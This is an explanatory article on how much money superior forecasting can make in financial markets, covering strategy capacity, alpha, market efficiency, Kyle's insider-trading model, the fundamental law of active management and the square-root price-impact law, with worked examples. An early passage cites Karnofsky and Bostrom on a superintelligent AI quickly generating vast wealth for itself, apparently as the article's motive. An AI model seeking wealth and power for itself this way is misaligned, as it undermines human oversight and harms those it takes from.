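# How much money superior analysis can make in financial markets

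## What does it mean for a trading strategy to have a capacity?

A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling securities, such as shares and bonds. Its capacity is the amount of money beyond which investing more no longer raises total profit. A strategy that makes 30% a year on $1 million may earn a much lower return on $1 billion, because its larger orders raise the prices it buys at and lower the prices it sells at. The money that superior analysis can make therefore depends both on how good the forecasts are and on how much money traders can invest using them.

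Capacity matters for AI because some writers expect advanced systems to get rich. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky lists the powers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in a superintelligent system, including the ability to "quickly generate vast wealth" for itself or its human allies. Trading is an obvious way to try, and how much the system could make would depend on the capacity of its strategies as well as its foresight.

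### From a forecast to a profit

Suppose a share trades at $100, and an analyst expects it to reach $104 within a month. The analyst's firm buys 1,000 shares for $100,000. If the forecast is right, the firm sells at $104 and makes $4,000 before trading costs.

Part of that $4,000 has nothing to do with the forecast. Investors want compensation for holding risky things, so shares in general tend to return more than safe loans do, and anyone can collect that reward by buying the whole market and waiting. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, separated the two parts with an equation, which he fitted to the records of 115 funds:

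R − R_f = α + β (R_m − R_f) + error

R is the portfolio's return, R_f is the risk-free rate (roughly what a short-term loan to the government pays) and R_m is the market's return. Beta, β, measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Suppose that in the month of the trade the risk-free rate was 0.3%, the market returned 1.3% and the share had a beta of 1.5. The ordinary return for bearing that much market risk was 0.3% + 1.5 × (1.3% − 0.3%) = 1.8%, or $1,800. The firm earned $2,200 more than that.

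Alpha (α) is the average of that extra return over many months. Jensen described it as "due solely to the manager's ability to forecast future security prices". Someone who picks shares at random and holds them can expect an alpha of zero, and someone who spends money on forecasts that fail will have a negative alpha. A single month's return is weak evidence of skill, because the error term in the equation is luck, which can easily account for $2,200.

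Investors often judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* gives as

S = (r − r_f) / σ

where r is the return, r_f the risk-free rate and σ the standard deviation of the returns, also called their volatility. A fund that returns 12% a year with a volatility of 8%, while the risk-free rate is 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2000), written at a trading firm called Prediction Company, used a close relative of this ratio to work out how long it takes to tell skill from luck. After t years, a strategy with a ratio of S should stand about S√t standard deviations above random trading. A ratio of 1, which Farmer says traders generally consider good, needs four years to reach two standard deviations, a common bar for evidence. A ratio of 2 needs one year. Even then the bar is easy to clear by trying often enough: with twenty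 independent and worthless strategies, there is better than one chance in three that at least one of them clears it.

### Funds, borrowed money and market makers

Much of the evidence on trading skill comes from hedge funds. According to the *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, these funds pool money from institutions and wealthy individuals and invest it more flexibly than mutual funds do. They can sell short, which means selling a security they do not own and buying it back later. This makes a profit if the price falls. In the example above, the firm could have sold short $150,000 of the whole market alongside its $100,000 of shares. Gains and losses from the market's movements would then have largely cancelled out, leaving mostly the result of the forecast.

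Hedge funds also use leverage, the ratio of a trader's positions to its own money. A fund with $100 million of its own that borrows another $200 million holds positions of $300 million, so its leverage is 3. If those positions gain 2%, the fund gains 6% on its own money before interest, and a 2% loss costs it 6%. Borrowing at close to the risk-free rate leaves the Sharpe ratio about the same, because the return above the risk-free rate and the volatility grow by the same factor. Leverage doesn't increase a strategy's capacity, because prices respond to the full $300 million of buying, whoever owns the money. A strategy with room for $300 million of positions therefore reaches its capacity with $100 million of the fund's own money at a leverage of 3.

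The SEC puts the typical fee at 1% to 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. If a $100 million fund earns a gross return of 15% in a year, a 2% charge removes $2 million and a fifth of the remaining $13 million removes another $2.6 million, leaving clients a net return of 10.4%. The gross figure is the right one for measuring how much money skill can take out of markets, since the trading also made the money that goes to fees. Value added, which is gross alpha multiplied by the fund's assets, gives the profit from skill in dollars.

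A market maker instead earns money from the spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. The SEC's *Market Maker* (2000) defines it as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. In an example from *Market Making* by Optiver, itself a market maker, the firm calculates that a share is worth $100, and offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.95 and sell 1,000 at $100.05. If one customer sells it 1,000 shares and another buys 1,000, it earns ten cents a share, or $100 in all.

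Our analyst's firm would have paid $100.05 a share for its 1,000 shares, which hardly matters when the forecast is $104. An order for 100,000 shares could push the price up much more. The SEC warns that a large order may have to go to several market makers at different prices, and in Farmer's model the market maker raises the price when customers as a group want to buy and lowers it when they want to sell. Price impact is the change in price caused by a trader's own buying or selling, and it is the main reason a strategy has a capacity.

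### Why there may be nothing left to forecast

A more basic doubt is whether the analyst can have an advantage at all. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn alpha. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, reviewed the evidence under three headings, according to how much information the price is supposed to contain:

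- In the weak form, prices reflect everything in the record of past prices. Studying charts of old prices earns no alpha.
- In the semi-strong form, prices also reflect other public information, such as earnings announcements. Reading company reports carefully earns no alpha either.
- In the strong form, prices reflect all information, including what only a few people know. Even a company's own executives could not profit from their secrets.

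An investor in a perfectly efficient market still earns the ordinary return for bearing risk. The efficient-market hypothesis only rules out expecting more than that. The hypothesis is hard to test because a researcher must first assume what the ordinary return is. An apparent alpha may mean that the market is inefficient or that the assumption left out some kind of risk.

Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. He called the full hypothesis "an extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. The strong form has fared worst. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* notes that stock prices usually jump when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already reflected it.

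Fama's paper also leaves room for superior analysis. Fama wrote that disagreement among investors about what news means does not make the market inefficient unless some of them can consistently evaluate available information more accurately than market prices reflect it. Whether such investors exist is an empirical question. Farmer imagined an extreme case, a "super-agent" who knows every other trader's strategy and capital, understands exactly how prices form and has every source of information. A lone super-agent could forecast prices and profit. If every trader knew as much, Farmer conjectured, the market would settle into the equilibrium of textbook theory. Farmer did not believe that super-agents exist, because good traders guard their secrets. But the model implies that, with no spread to pay, any predictability is profitable for a trader who keeps their capital small enough.

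### When is a strategy full?

*Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) defines a trading strategy's capacity as the level of investment at which profit is greatest. According to the paper, this level is finite only because price impact makes trading costs grow faster than the investment. If costs rose only in proportion to the investment, a strategy that earned 2% after costs on $1 million would also earn 2% on $1 trillion, and its profit could grow without limit. Other writers define the limit differently, and people who say that a strategy is full may mean any of three things.

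Some people use capacity to mean the amount of money at which a strategy's percentage return starts to fall. Morningstar's *When is an Equity Fund Too Big for its Own Good?* defines it as the most money a strategy can run "without harming its alpha generation potential". In *The Capacity of an Equity Strategy*, a white paper from the investment firm GMO, Vangelisti (2006) pointed out that a strict reading of such a definition puts capacity at practically zero. Alpha falls as soon as a paper portfolio is traded with real orders, and it keeps falling as the orders grow.

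Others define capacity by the return on the last dollar added. *Capacity Analysis for Equity Funds* (O'Neill, Schmidt and Warren, 2017) defines "effective capacity" as the size at which any further investment would earn less alpha than a required minimum. The minimum has to cover the manager's fee and compensate investors for the risk of active management.

The last meaning of capacity is the size at which a strategy's total dollar profit peaks. Perold and Salomon (1991), in *The Right Amount of Assets Under Management*, argued that as a fund grows, its dollar profit can keep rising while its percentage return falls, up to a point. This meaning is the one that matters for how much money better analysis can make.

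These points can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, a strategy earns an alpha of 10% on its first dollar, and that alpha falls by one percentage point for every $1 billion it manages. The straight-line decline follows Farmer's model, and the figures are after trading costs but before fees.

| Fund size | Alpha on the whole fund | Alpha on the last dollar added | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
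| $1 billion | 9% | 8% | $90 million |
| $2 billion | 8% | 6% | $160 million |
| $3 billion | 7% | 4% | $210 million |
| $4 billion | 6% | 2% | $240 million |
| $5 billion | 5% | 0% | $250 million |
| $6 billion | 4% | −2% | $240 million |
| $8 billion | 2% | −6% | $160 million |
| $10 billion | 0% | −10% | $0 |

The percentage return falls from the start, but total profit keeps rising until the fund reaches $5 billion. Investors who require 2% on the last dollar should stop at $4 billion, although the fund as a whole is still making 6%. The last dollar earns less than the average dollar because its orders also worsen the prices that the rest of the fund gets. Alpha Architect's *Capacity Analysis for Equity Funds* (2018), a summary of the paper by O'Neill and colleagues, describes a similar case, a simulated strategy of buying recent winners among large stocks. At $10.7 billion, its average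 alpha was above 6% and its marginal alpha was 2%.

Past the peak, the invented fund's profit falls because it trades all its money, which it does not have to do. Perold and Salomon assume that a manager with too much money skips some trades, so total dollar profit stays at its peak while the percentage return falls.

A fee based on assets gives the manager a reason to grow the fund beyond the size that is best for clients. If the invented fund charges 2% of assets, its clients keep $160 million a year at $4 billion but only $150 million at $5 billion. At $8 billion, the manager collects $160 million, which is the entire profit. Perold and Salomon recommend performance fees because a manager paid out of profits earns less if the fund grows too large. Farmer notes that successful managers close their funds to new money, and the best-known case is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund.

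Vangelisti ran a more realistic simulation of one strategy for choosing emerging-market shares from 1993 to 2004, adding $1 billion to the fund in each run. Each trade cost 0.2% in commission, plus 0.3% for every tenth of a day's normal volume that the fund traded. As the fund grew from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $20 billion, alpha after these costs fell from 9.42% to 6.63% and then 5.24%, while yearly profit rose from $94 million to $663 million and then $1,048 million. The strategy's capacity depends on how it is defined. It is about $50 billion if the aim is the largest dollar profit, about $22 billion if the whole fund must meet the strategy's stated target of 5% alpha, and about $10 billion if each added billion must earn 5%, because the eleventh billion added only $48 million.

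Vangelisti thought it dangerous to take even these figures at face value, since real strategies tend to fall short of their simulations. He suggested trusting only the rate at which the simulated alpha declined as assets grew. A real fund that had earned 6.2% with $1 billion could lose about a fifth of its alpha and still meet the 5% target. The simulated alpha had fallen by a fifth at $6 billion, so the fund's capacity would be about $6 billion rather than the estimated $22 billion.

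Capacity also depends on market conditions and the kind of strategy. Vangelisti wrote that running $2 billion in emerging markets during the Asian crisis of 1997 was a completely different experience from running it at the end of 2004, when trading volumes were high. Landier, Simon and Thesmar calculate in *The Capacity of Trading Strategies* that performance declines more slowly with size when a strategy trades liquid stocks and relies on signals that last. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), on a strategy for gold futures, finds a growth curve with a clear maximum but does not give an exact dollar ceiling, partly because the ceiling depends on how many other traders hold similar positions (crowding).

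A strategy can also stop making money without having reached its capacity. Trend followers buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, and the faster versions of this strategy have earned little since 2008. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) tested whether this was because too much money was following the same trends, by recalculating the returns with no trading costs or execution delay. If crowding had been the cause, the profits should have come back. They stayed flat, so the signal itself had weakened, and a smaller fund would have done no better.

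A trader with good forecasts therefore faces three limits. Its own buying moves the price towards the forecast, so each further dollar earns less. Rivals find the same pattern and trade on it, which shrinks the advantage over time. And because alpha comes out of other people's returns, the trader needs enough people willing to lose, including noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a security's value, such as needing cash.

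## Who pays for the profits of better analysis, and how large can they be in theory?

Alpha must come from other investors' returns because the market's return is the average of what everyone in it earns. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) proves this by dividing investors into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its value, so a company that makes up 3% of the market makes up 3% of their portfolios. All other investors are active. Before costs, passive investors earn the market's return, so active investors, who hold the rest of the market, must earn the same return on average.

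Suppose a market is worth $100 billion and returns 8% in a year. Passive investors hold $40 billion and earn 8%. Active investors hold the other $60 billion and together also earn 8%, or $4.8 billion. If skilled funds with $10 billion earn 14%, the remaining $50 billion can earn only 6.8%. The skilled funds' $600 million gain over the market return equals the other active investors' shortfall.

After costs, active investors as a group fall behind, because they pay for research and trade more. Elm Wealth (2023) estimates that average expenses are roughly 0.6 percentage points a year higher for active US share funds than for index funds, which copy a market index. On the $60 billion in the example, that would be $360 million a year. Sharpe noted that professional managers as a group can still beat the market after costs, but only if individuals who invest for themselves lose enough to pay for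 it.

### Passive investors pay a little too

Sharpe's proof covers a single period in which the list of securities stays the same and passive investors already own their portfolios. Sharpe set the exceptions aside in footnotes, but Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, argued that they matter. Companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and enter and leave indexes, so even a passive investor has to trade. Someone who bought every US share in 1926 and then did nothing would have owned only about 60% of the market ten years later. Keeping up with new listings, other share issues, buybacks and delistings takes trades worth about 5.3% of the portfolio a year.

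Active investors can profit from those trades. Companies that go public have on average sold their shares for 10% to 20% less than the price at which the shares then trade. Informed investors ask for the cheap offerings and avoid the expensive ones, so passive investors end up with a larger share of the expensive ones. New listings make up about 1.2% of the market each year, and Pedersen estimates that an average discount of 15% costs passive investors about 0.18% a year.

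Index funds have a similar problem. Shares joining the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day they joined, and many index funds bought after the rise. Pedersen cites an estimate by Antti Petajisto that this kind of trading costs S&P 500 index funds at least 0.21% to 0.28% a year, or $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion for every $1 trillion that follows the index.

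Active investors as a group can therefore earn a small positive alpha before costs. Pedersen works for AQR, which sells active management, but he doesn't claim much more than that and thinks the gain may be smaller than typical active management fees. The gain is also still a transfer, with the money coming from passive investors instead of other active ones.

### Why do the losers go on trading?

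Most of the money for alpha probably comes from within Sharpe's active group, which includes everyone who is not perfectly passive. Pedersen lists several kinds of investor there who may lose to better-informed traders. Many of them get something in return:

- A household or a fund that needs cash sells now and accepts a worse price.
- A pension fund buys bonds to match the pensions it owes. It gives up some return to make its finances safer.
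- A central bank may buy or sell its currency to steer the economy, whether or not the trade makes money.
- Investors who cannot borrow buy risky shares to get higher returns. They pay more for those shares than investors who can borrow would.

Others make mistakes, such as paying too much for fashionable companies. They may believe they have an advantage, or may never compare their results with the market's. According to Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, a trading signal usually means that someone else is making an error. In its example, a clumsy seller would push a share down by 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the pattern buys when the share has fallen by half a percent and waits for it to recover.

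The seller in that example is better off because the price would have fallen twice as far without the trader. Competition helps the seller further, since a rival can accept a slightly smaller profit and buy when the price is down only 0.45%. The trader's profit is partly payment for a service, and it shrinks as more traders offer that service.

### Why prices must leave something for analysts

Competition shrinks these profits but cannot eliminate them when analysis costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows why, using a model in which a share's future payoff has two parts. Anyone can discover the first part by paying for research, but nobody can discover the second. Traders who do not pay can still infer what the others know from the price, though random changes in the supply of shares, which represent noise trading, make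 this harder.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. When few traders have paid, the price contains little of what they know, and research gives them a large advantage.
2. As more traders pay, their orders push the price closer to the value they have worked out. Those who did not pay learn more from the price for free, and the informed traders have fewer uninformed ones to profit from.
3. Traders stop buying research when the advantage it gives is worth only what it costs.
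4. If there were no noise, the price would reveal everything the informed traders knew. Each of them could then stop paying and do just as well.
5. If they all stopped, the price would contain no research at all, and it would pay somebody to start again. The market could never settle.

Grossman and Stiglitz called the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium": prices stay wrong by just enough to pay for the work of correcting them. They also calculated how wrong that is. The share of the discoverable information that ends up in the price is

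1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here c is the cost of research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the discoverable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the undiscoverable part. Suppose research costs $10,000 and can explain a tenth of the variance in the payoff, so n is 1/9. Suppose also that a is one per million dollars, the risk aversion of someone who would just about accept an even chance of winning $1 million or losing $500,000. The price then contains 82% of what research could discover. If the cost falls to $1,000, it contains 98%.

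The formula does not include the amount of noise. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it until the price is as accurate as before. A market with many noise traders can therefore support many analysts without its prices being less accurate.

### What happens when analysis becomes cheap?

In the same example, cutting the cost of research by nine-tenths leads about 3.5 times as many traders to buy it, provided that some still choose not to. Prices become more accurate, but total spending on research falls by about two-thirds. The total advantage traders get from research falls by the same proportion, because each trader's advantage equals the cost of the research.

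If research becomes cheap enough, every trader buys it. They then all know the same thing and have little reason to trade with one another. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that markets with very informative prices are likely to be thin, meaning that little trading takes place.

In their model, every trader is too small to move prices and can buy the same research. A large trader with a forecast that nobody else can get can move prices and doesn't have to share its advantage, but its orders reveal part of the forecast to other traders.

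### The most that perfect knowledge can earn

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) works out how much an informed trader can make. In the model, one trader knows exactly what a share will be worth at the end of the day, while noise traders buy and sell at random. Competing market makers see only the total of everyone's orders, so they can't tell the informed trader's orders from the rest. They set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, so they make no profit on average.

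Write p₀ for the price before trading and v for the final value. The informed trader buys x shares, and the noise traders together buy u shares, where a negative number means selling. The standard deviation of v around p₀ is σ_v, and the standard deviation of u around zero is σ_u. Both follow normal distributions. Suppose that market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying:

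p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The noise traders' orders average zero, so the informed trader expects a profit of

x(v − p₀ − λx)

Buying more shares earns the gain on more shares but also raises the price of all of them. The profit is greatest when

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

At that point the trader's buying has moved the price halfway to the true value, and the expected profit is (v − p₀)² / 4λ.

Market makers know that the informed trader will do this, and choose λ accordingly. The best estimate of v from the total order uses the covariance between the two divided by the variance of the total order:

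λ = (σ_v² / 2λ) / (σ_v² / 4λ² + σ_u²)

Solving this gives λ = σ_v / 2σ_u. The average value of (v − p₀)² is σ_v², so the trader's average profit is

σ_v² / 4λ = ½ σ_v σ_u

A trader who knows the share's final value exactly therefore earns only half the product of two standard deviations, that of the value and that of noise trading. Doubling the uncertainty about the value doubles the profit, and so does doubling the noise trading, because the trader can then hide an order twice as large.

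Suppose the share trades at $100, its value at the end of the day has a standard deviation of 2%, and the noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of $50 million, or 500,000 shares. Net buying of 500,000 shares then raises the price by $1. If the trader knows the share is worth $102, it buys 500,000 shares at an expected price of $101 and makes $500,000. The average profit over all days is also $500,000, since ½ × 2% × $50 million = $500,000. Over 250 trading days, that comes to $125 million from trading one company's shares.

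The $50 million is a net figure, and noise traders' total trading can be far larger. If 10,000 people each trade $50,000 and decide independently whether to buy or sell, they trade $500 million, but most of their orders cancel out. The standard deviation of their net orders is only $5 million, so the ceiling falls to $50,000 a day. An informed trader can make much more from noise traders when they tend to buy or sell together.

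### How much is a better forecast worth?

Real traders only have forecasts. If a forecast has a correlation of ρ with the true value, the part of the value that the trader can predict has a standard deviation of ρσ_v. Putting that into Kyle's formula in place of σ_v gives

profit = ½ ρ σ_v σ_u

In the example, a trader with a correlation of 0.1 earns $50,000 a day, one with a correlation of 0.2 earns $100,000, and one with perfect foresight earns $500,000. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a trader starting at 0.1 can multiply its profit by at most ten. The better trader makes more on each share because its orders are more often right, though they are no larger on average. Market makers protect themselves against a trader with perfect foresight by moving the price ten times as far as they would at a correlation of 0.1 for an order of the same size.

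### Trading slowly doubles the profit

In this version of the model, the informed trader can trade only once. Kyle also let the trader split the order into small pieces and trade continuously through the day. The average profit then doubles to σ_v σ_u, or $1 million a day in the example, and the noise traders lose the same amount. Half of the profit comes from buying gradually as the price moves from p₀ to v, and the other half comes from noise traders, who keep pushing the price away from v and giving the informed trader another chance to profit. By the end of the day, the price reflects everything the informed trader knew.

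Seeing further ahead does not raise this ceiling. If daily changes in value are independent, and so are daily noise orders, both standard deviations grow with the square root of time, so σ_v σ_u is 20 times as large over a month of 20 trading days as over one day. A trader who knows the price at the end of the month can make $20 million over the month, the same as a trader who learns each day's closing price in the morning.

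The exact figures from Kyle's model depend on the price rising linearly with order size, but measurements of large orders show a price change closer to proportional to the square root of order size.

### Rivals who know the same thing

The profit falls when several traders have the same information. Each still wants to hold back its orders to keep the price low, but it also knows that its rivals will take whatever profit it leaves. If M equally informed traders each place one order, the same steps as before give them a combined profit of

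√M / (M + 1) × σ_v σ_u

| Equally informed traders | Combined profit per day | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $471,000 | $236,000 |
| 5 | $373,000 | $75,000 |
| 10 | $287,000 | $29,000 |
| 100 | $99,000 | $990 |

Ten informed traders together make little more than half of what one would have made alone. Noise traders keep the difference because they trade at better prices.

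Repeated trading makes the competition much harsher. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) found in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* that when two or more traders share the same information, they rush to use it before their rivals do. As the time between rounds of trading shrinks to zero, their trades reveal all of the information at once. Orders then no longer move the price, so noise traders lose nothing and the informed traders' profit disappears. A single informed trader, by contrast, doubles its profit by trading continuously.

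Traders do better when they know different things than when they know the same things. In *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, by Choi and Larsen (2026), each trader knows one piece of the share's value, and the value is the sum of the pieces. Back, Cao and Willard (2000) had studied the same situation with continuous trading and found that, from some point onwards, the price contains less information than if one trader had known everything. Some information stays private until late in the day, and trading becomes very expensive near the end. Choi and Larsen proved that trading in separate rounds gives almost the same outcome if the rounds are frequent enough. A forecast that nobody else has can therefore be worth more than a slightly better version of one that everybody has.

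Rivals might also agree to trade as one, which could raise the combined profit of ten equally informed traders in the table from $287,000 to $500,000. But Banerjee and Malikov (2025), in *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty*, found that when traders are very unsure how much noise trading there is, one competing trader can expect to earn more than a whole colluding group.

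### Many weak forecasts

So far the trader has been forecasting one share. Grinold's fundamental law of active management, which the investment researcher Richard Grinold published in 1989, describes what happens when it forecasts many:

IR = IC × √N

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. N is the number of independent bets in a year. The information ratio (IR) is alpha divided by the volatility of alpha, so it works like a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that comes from skill.

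The square root arises because gains and losses on independent bets partly cancel. Suppose each bet has a volatility of $1 million and an average profit of 0.05 times that, or $50,000. This is about as good as calling a fair coin correctly 52.5% of the time. With 400 independent bets, the average profit grows 400-fold to $20 million, while the volatility grows only by the square root of 400, also to $20 million. The information ratio is therefore 1. A trader can double it by becoming twice as skilled or by finding four times as many bets.

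Bets are rarely independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of r between their results, the volatility grows faster, and the formula becomes

IR = IC × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)r))

A correlation of only 0.01 is enough to do a lot of damage:

| Bets per year | IR if the bets are independent | IR if each pair has a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2,500 | 2.50 | 0.49 |
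| 10,000 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

This trader can never do better than it would with 100 independent bets, no matter how many bets it makes. Buying 50 oil companies because of one forecast about oil is closer to one bet than to 50. Repeating yesterday's forecast when nothing has changed also adds hardly anything.

Correlations can also jump when traders are under pressure. Capital Gains gives the example of the August 2007 "quant quake". Many funds had spread their money across the same group of strategies and borrowed to increase their returns. When some of them began to sell, prices moved against the others, and strategies that had looked independent lost money together. A trader who had measured the correlations in calmer years would have greatly overestimated how many independent bets they had.

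The fundamental law doesn't limit how many dollars a trader can make, because it leaves out price impact, but Kyle's formula can supply a limit. Suppose there are 400 shares like the one in the earlier example, and market makers can't use the orders in one share to learn about another. A trader whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 makes $25,000 a day from each share, or $10 million a day in all. A trader who knew one share's future price perfectly would make $500,000 a day. Traders can therefore make far more from weak forecasts in many markets than from a perfect forecast in one, because each market has its own noise traders.

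### How firm is the ceiling?

Kyle assumed that market makers know how good the informed trader is. If they don't, a trader that suddenly improves can briefly earn far more than the ceiling. Suppose that market makers still set prices for a correlation of 0.1 when the trader's foresight has become perfect. Kyle's equations then give a profit of $5 million a day, which is a hundred times the old profit instead of ten times. Noise traders still lose only $50,000 of this, and market makers lose the rest. The trader's orders would be ten times as large as before, with a standard deviation of $500 million, compared with $50 million for noise orders. Market makers losing nearly $5 million a day in one share would have good reason to notice and start moving prices further in response to orders.

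Other assumptions make the ceiling too high. Kyle's trader doesn't mind risk and never runs out of money, whereas a cautious trader would place smaller orders. Kyle also pointed out that real market makers need some profit to stay in business, and that profit has to come from the people who trade with them.

The most important assumption is that noise traders keep trading the same amount however much they lose. With a forecast correlation of 0.1, the noise traders in the example lose $50,000 a day, or 0.1% of their typical net order of $50 million. Against a trader with perfect foresight, they would lose 1%, or $500,000 a day. If that made them trade half as much, the informed trader would earn only $250,000 a day. If they traded a tenth as much, the informed trader would earn $50,000 a day, the same as with the weak forecast.

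The trader might prefer to take less from noise traders so that they stay in the market. But market makers set prices according to what they expect the trader to do, and they can't see which orders the trader has sent. Kyle doubted that the trader could keep a promise to hold back when it could trade anonymously and gain so much by cheating.

When some uninformed traders leave a market, those who remain can also lose more. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) explains that market makers lose money to informed traders and recover it from everyone else through the spread. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $98 or $102, and one customer in ten knows which. To break even, market makers must sell at $100.20 and buy at $99.80. If half of the uninformed customers leave, about 18% of the remaining customers are informed, and market makers have to widen the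 spread from 40 cents to 73 cents. The wider spread may drive more people away. Vives cites work by James Dow in which the same market can settle with either a lot of trading and a small spread or little trading and a large one, depending on what people expect.

Some noise traders also react to prices. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (Noh, 2026) adds people who buy after a price rises and people who buy after it falls. The market still has a single outcome, close to the one in Kyle's model, when these reactions are weak, but strong reactions may lead to several outcomes or no stable one, and Kyle's formula is then no longer reliable.

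How quickly noise traders would leave depends on why they trade. Someone who trades shares for fun can stop, and someone who keeps losing to professionals can buy an index fund. Pedersen expects passive investing to keep growing for this reason. A pension fund with benefits to pay has less choice, and may accept losing 1% on an occasional trade to get the cash it needs.

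## How does a trader's own size reduce its profit?

In real markets, doubling the size of an order moves the price about 1.4 times as far, compared with twice as far in Kyle's model. This difference affects how much money a trader can profitably invest based on a good forecast.

### Why splitting an order doesn't hide it

Large investors rarely send an order all at once, because too little is on offer at any moment. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that traders have posted. *A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin* (Donier and Bonart, 2014) reports that the book for ordinary stocks holds less than 1% of the volume that trades in a day. An investor who wants to trade 2% of the day's volume therefore splits the order into many small pieces and sends them over minutes, hours or days. Researchers call the whole order a metaorder and the pieces child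 orders.

Splitting a large purchase into smaller ones gives new sellers time to arrive, but the price still rises. The trader buys first from the people willing to accept the lowest price, then has to pay a little more to buy from others. Other traders also raise their prices when they see more buying than selling, as in Kyle's model.

The square-root law gives the average size of the rise:

I = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

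I is the price impact, the average percentage change in price between the start and the end of the metaorder. Q is the size of the metaorder and V is the security's total daily trading volume, both in dollars. σ is the security's daily volatility. Y is a constant that researchers estimate from data. Bouchaud (2022), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, puts Y at about 0.5 for US stocks, and other estimates are closer to 1.

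Suppose a share has a daily volume of $1 billion and a volatility of 2%, and Y is 1. An order for $10 million is 1% of the volume, so it moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order for $40 million moves it by 0.4%, so the last $30 million moves the price as much as the first $10 million.

Small orders move prices more than traders once thought. Bouchaud recalls that in the 1980s traders commonly believed buying 2% of a day's volume might move a price by 0.01%. With Y at 0.5, the law gives 0.14% for an order of that size in the example share.

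The formula does not include how long the order takes. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of trading while it runs and the other 1%. The 0.1% order takes ten times as long but moves the price about as far as the other.

### How well does the law fit?

A share with a volatility of 2% moves by far more than 0.2% on most days for other reasons, so nobody can see the impact of a single order. Researchers have to average over thousands of orders to measure it, and for a long time most researchers had data only on the orders of one hedge fund.

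Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used data on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They counted a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one metaorder. They assumed that impact grows with Q^δ, where Q is the metaorder's size, and measured δ for each liquid stock in two periods, which gave 2,299 estimates. The average was 0.489. To test whether the gap from the square-root law's 0.5 was meaningful, they simulated prices with δ set to exactly 0.5 and measured δ in the same way. The simulation also gave an average of 0.489, with nearly as much variation between stocks as the real data. The average across 1,293 active traders was 0.493, so the law does not seem to depend much on who is trading or why.

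The same pattern appears in markets very different from Tokyo's. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, measured an exponent of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures orders from Capital Fund Management (CFM), a Paris hedge fund where Bouchaud works. Donier and Bonart found the square-root law in more than a million Bitcoin metaorders on the MtGox exchange between 2011 and 2013, whose sizes varied by a factor of 10,000. MtGox charged most users 0.6% a trade, which kept nearly all professional market makers away. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line. The Apple result is weaker evidence because the data do not identify traders, so Vasaikar had to infer which trades belonged together.

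Traders buy when they expect a price to rise, so some of the rise that follows their trades might have happened anyway. CFM tested this in 2010 and 2011 by placing trades at random. Bouchaud reports that the short-term impact of these trades was indistinguishable from that of CFM's ordinary trades. But CFM mostly forecasts prices more than a day ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how prices respond to a trader with strong forecasts for the next hour.

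Nearly all the measurements cover orders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume. The futures orders ranged from 0.01% to 10% of daily volume, with an average near 0.1%. Bouchaud warns that data on larger orders are scarce and that the law may not hold for them.

### Why a square root?

Researchers agree more about the law than about its cause. Bouchaud's preferred explanation is that many investors have a price in mind at which they would sell, but don't post an offer until the market gets close. Those willing to sell near today's price have mostly done so already, so there are few sellers just above it and more further up. If the amount for sale at a distance x above the current price is proportional to x, the total for sale up to that distance is proportional to x². Buying a quantity Q therefore pushes the price up by a distance proportional to √Q.

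Bouchaud and colleagues admit that the full model behind this explanation produces the right law only for orders that make up a large share of trading. For smaller orders, it predicts that trading ten times more slowly would cut the impact by a factor of about 3.2, but the data show no such effect.

Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, starts from the fact that past price changes barely help predict future ones. If an investor's buying pushed the price along a predictable path, other traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. The remaining impact must therefore build up like a series of random steps. The typical distance covered in n such steps grows with √n, so an order with four times as many child orders has twice the impact.

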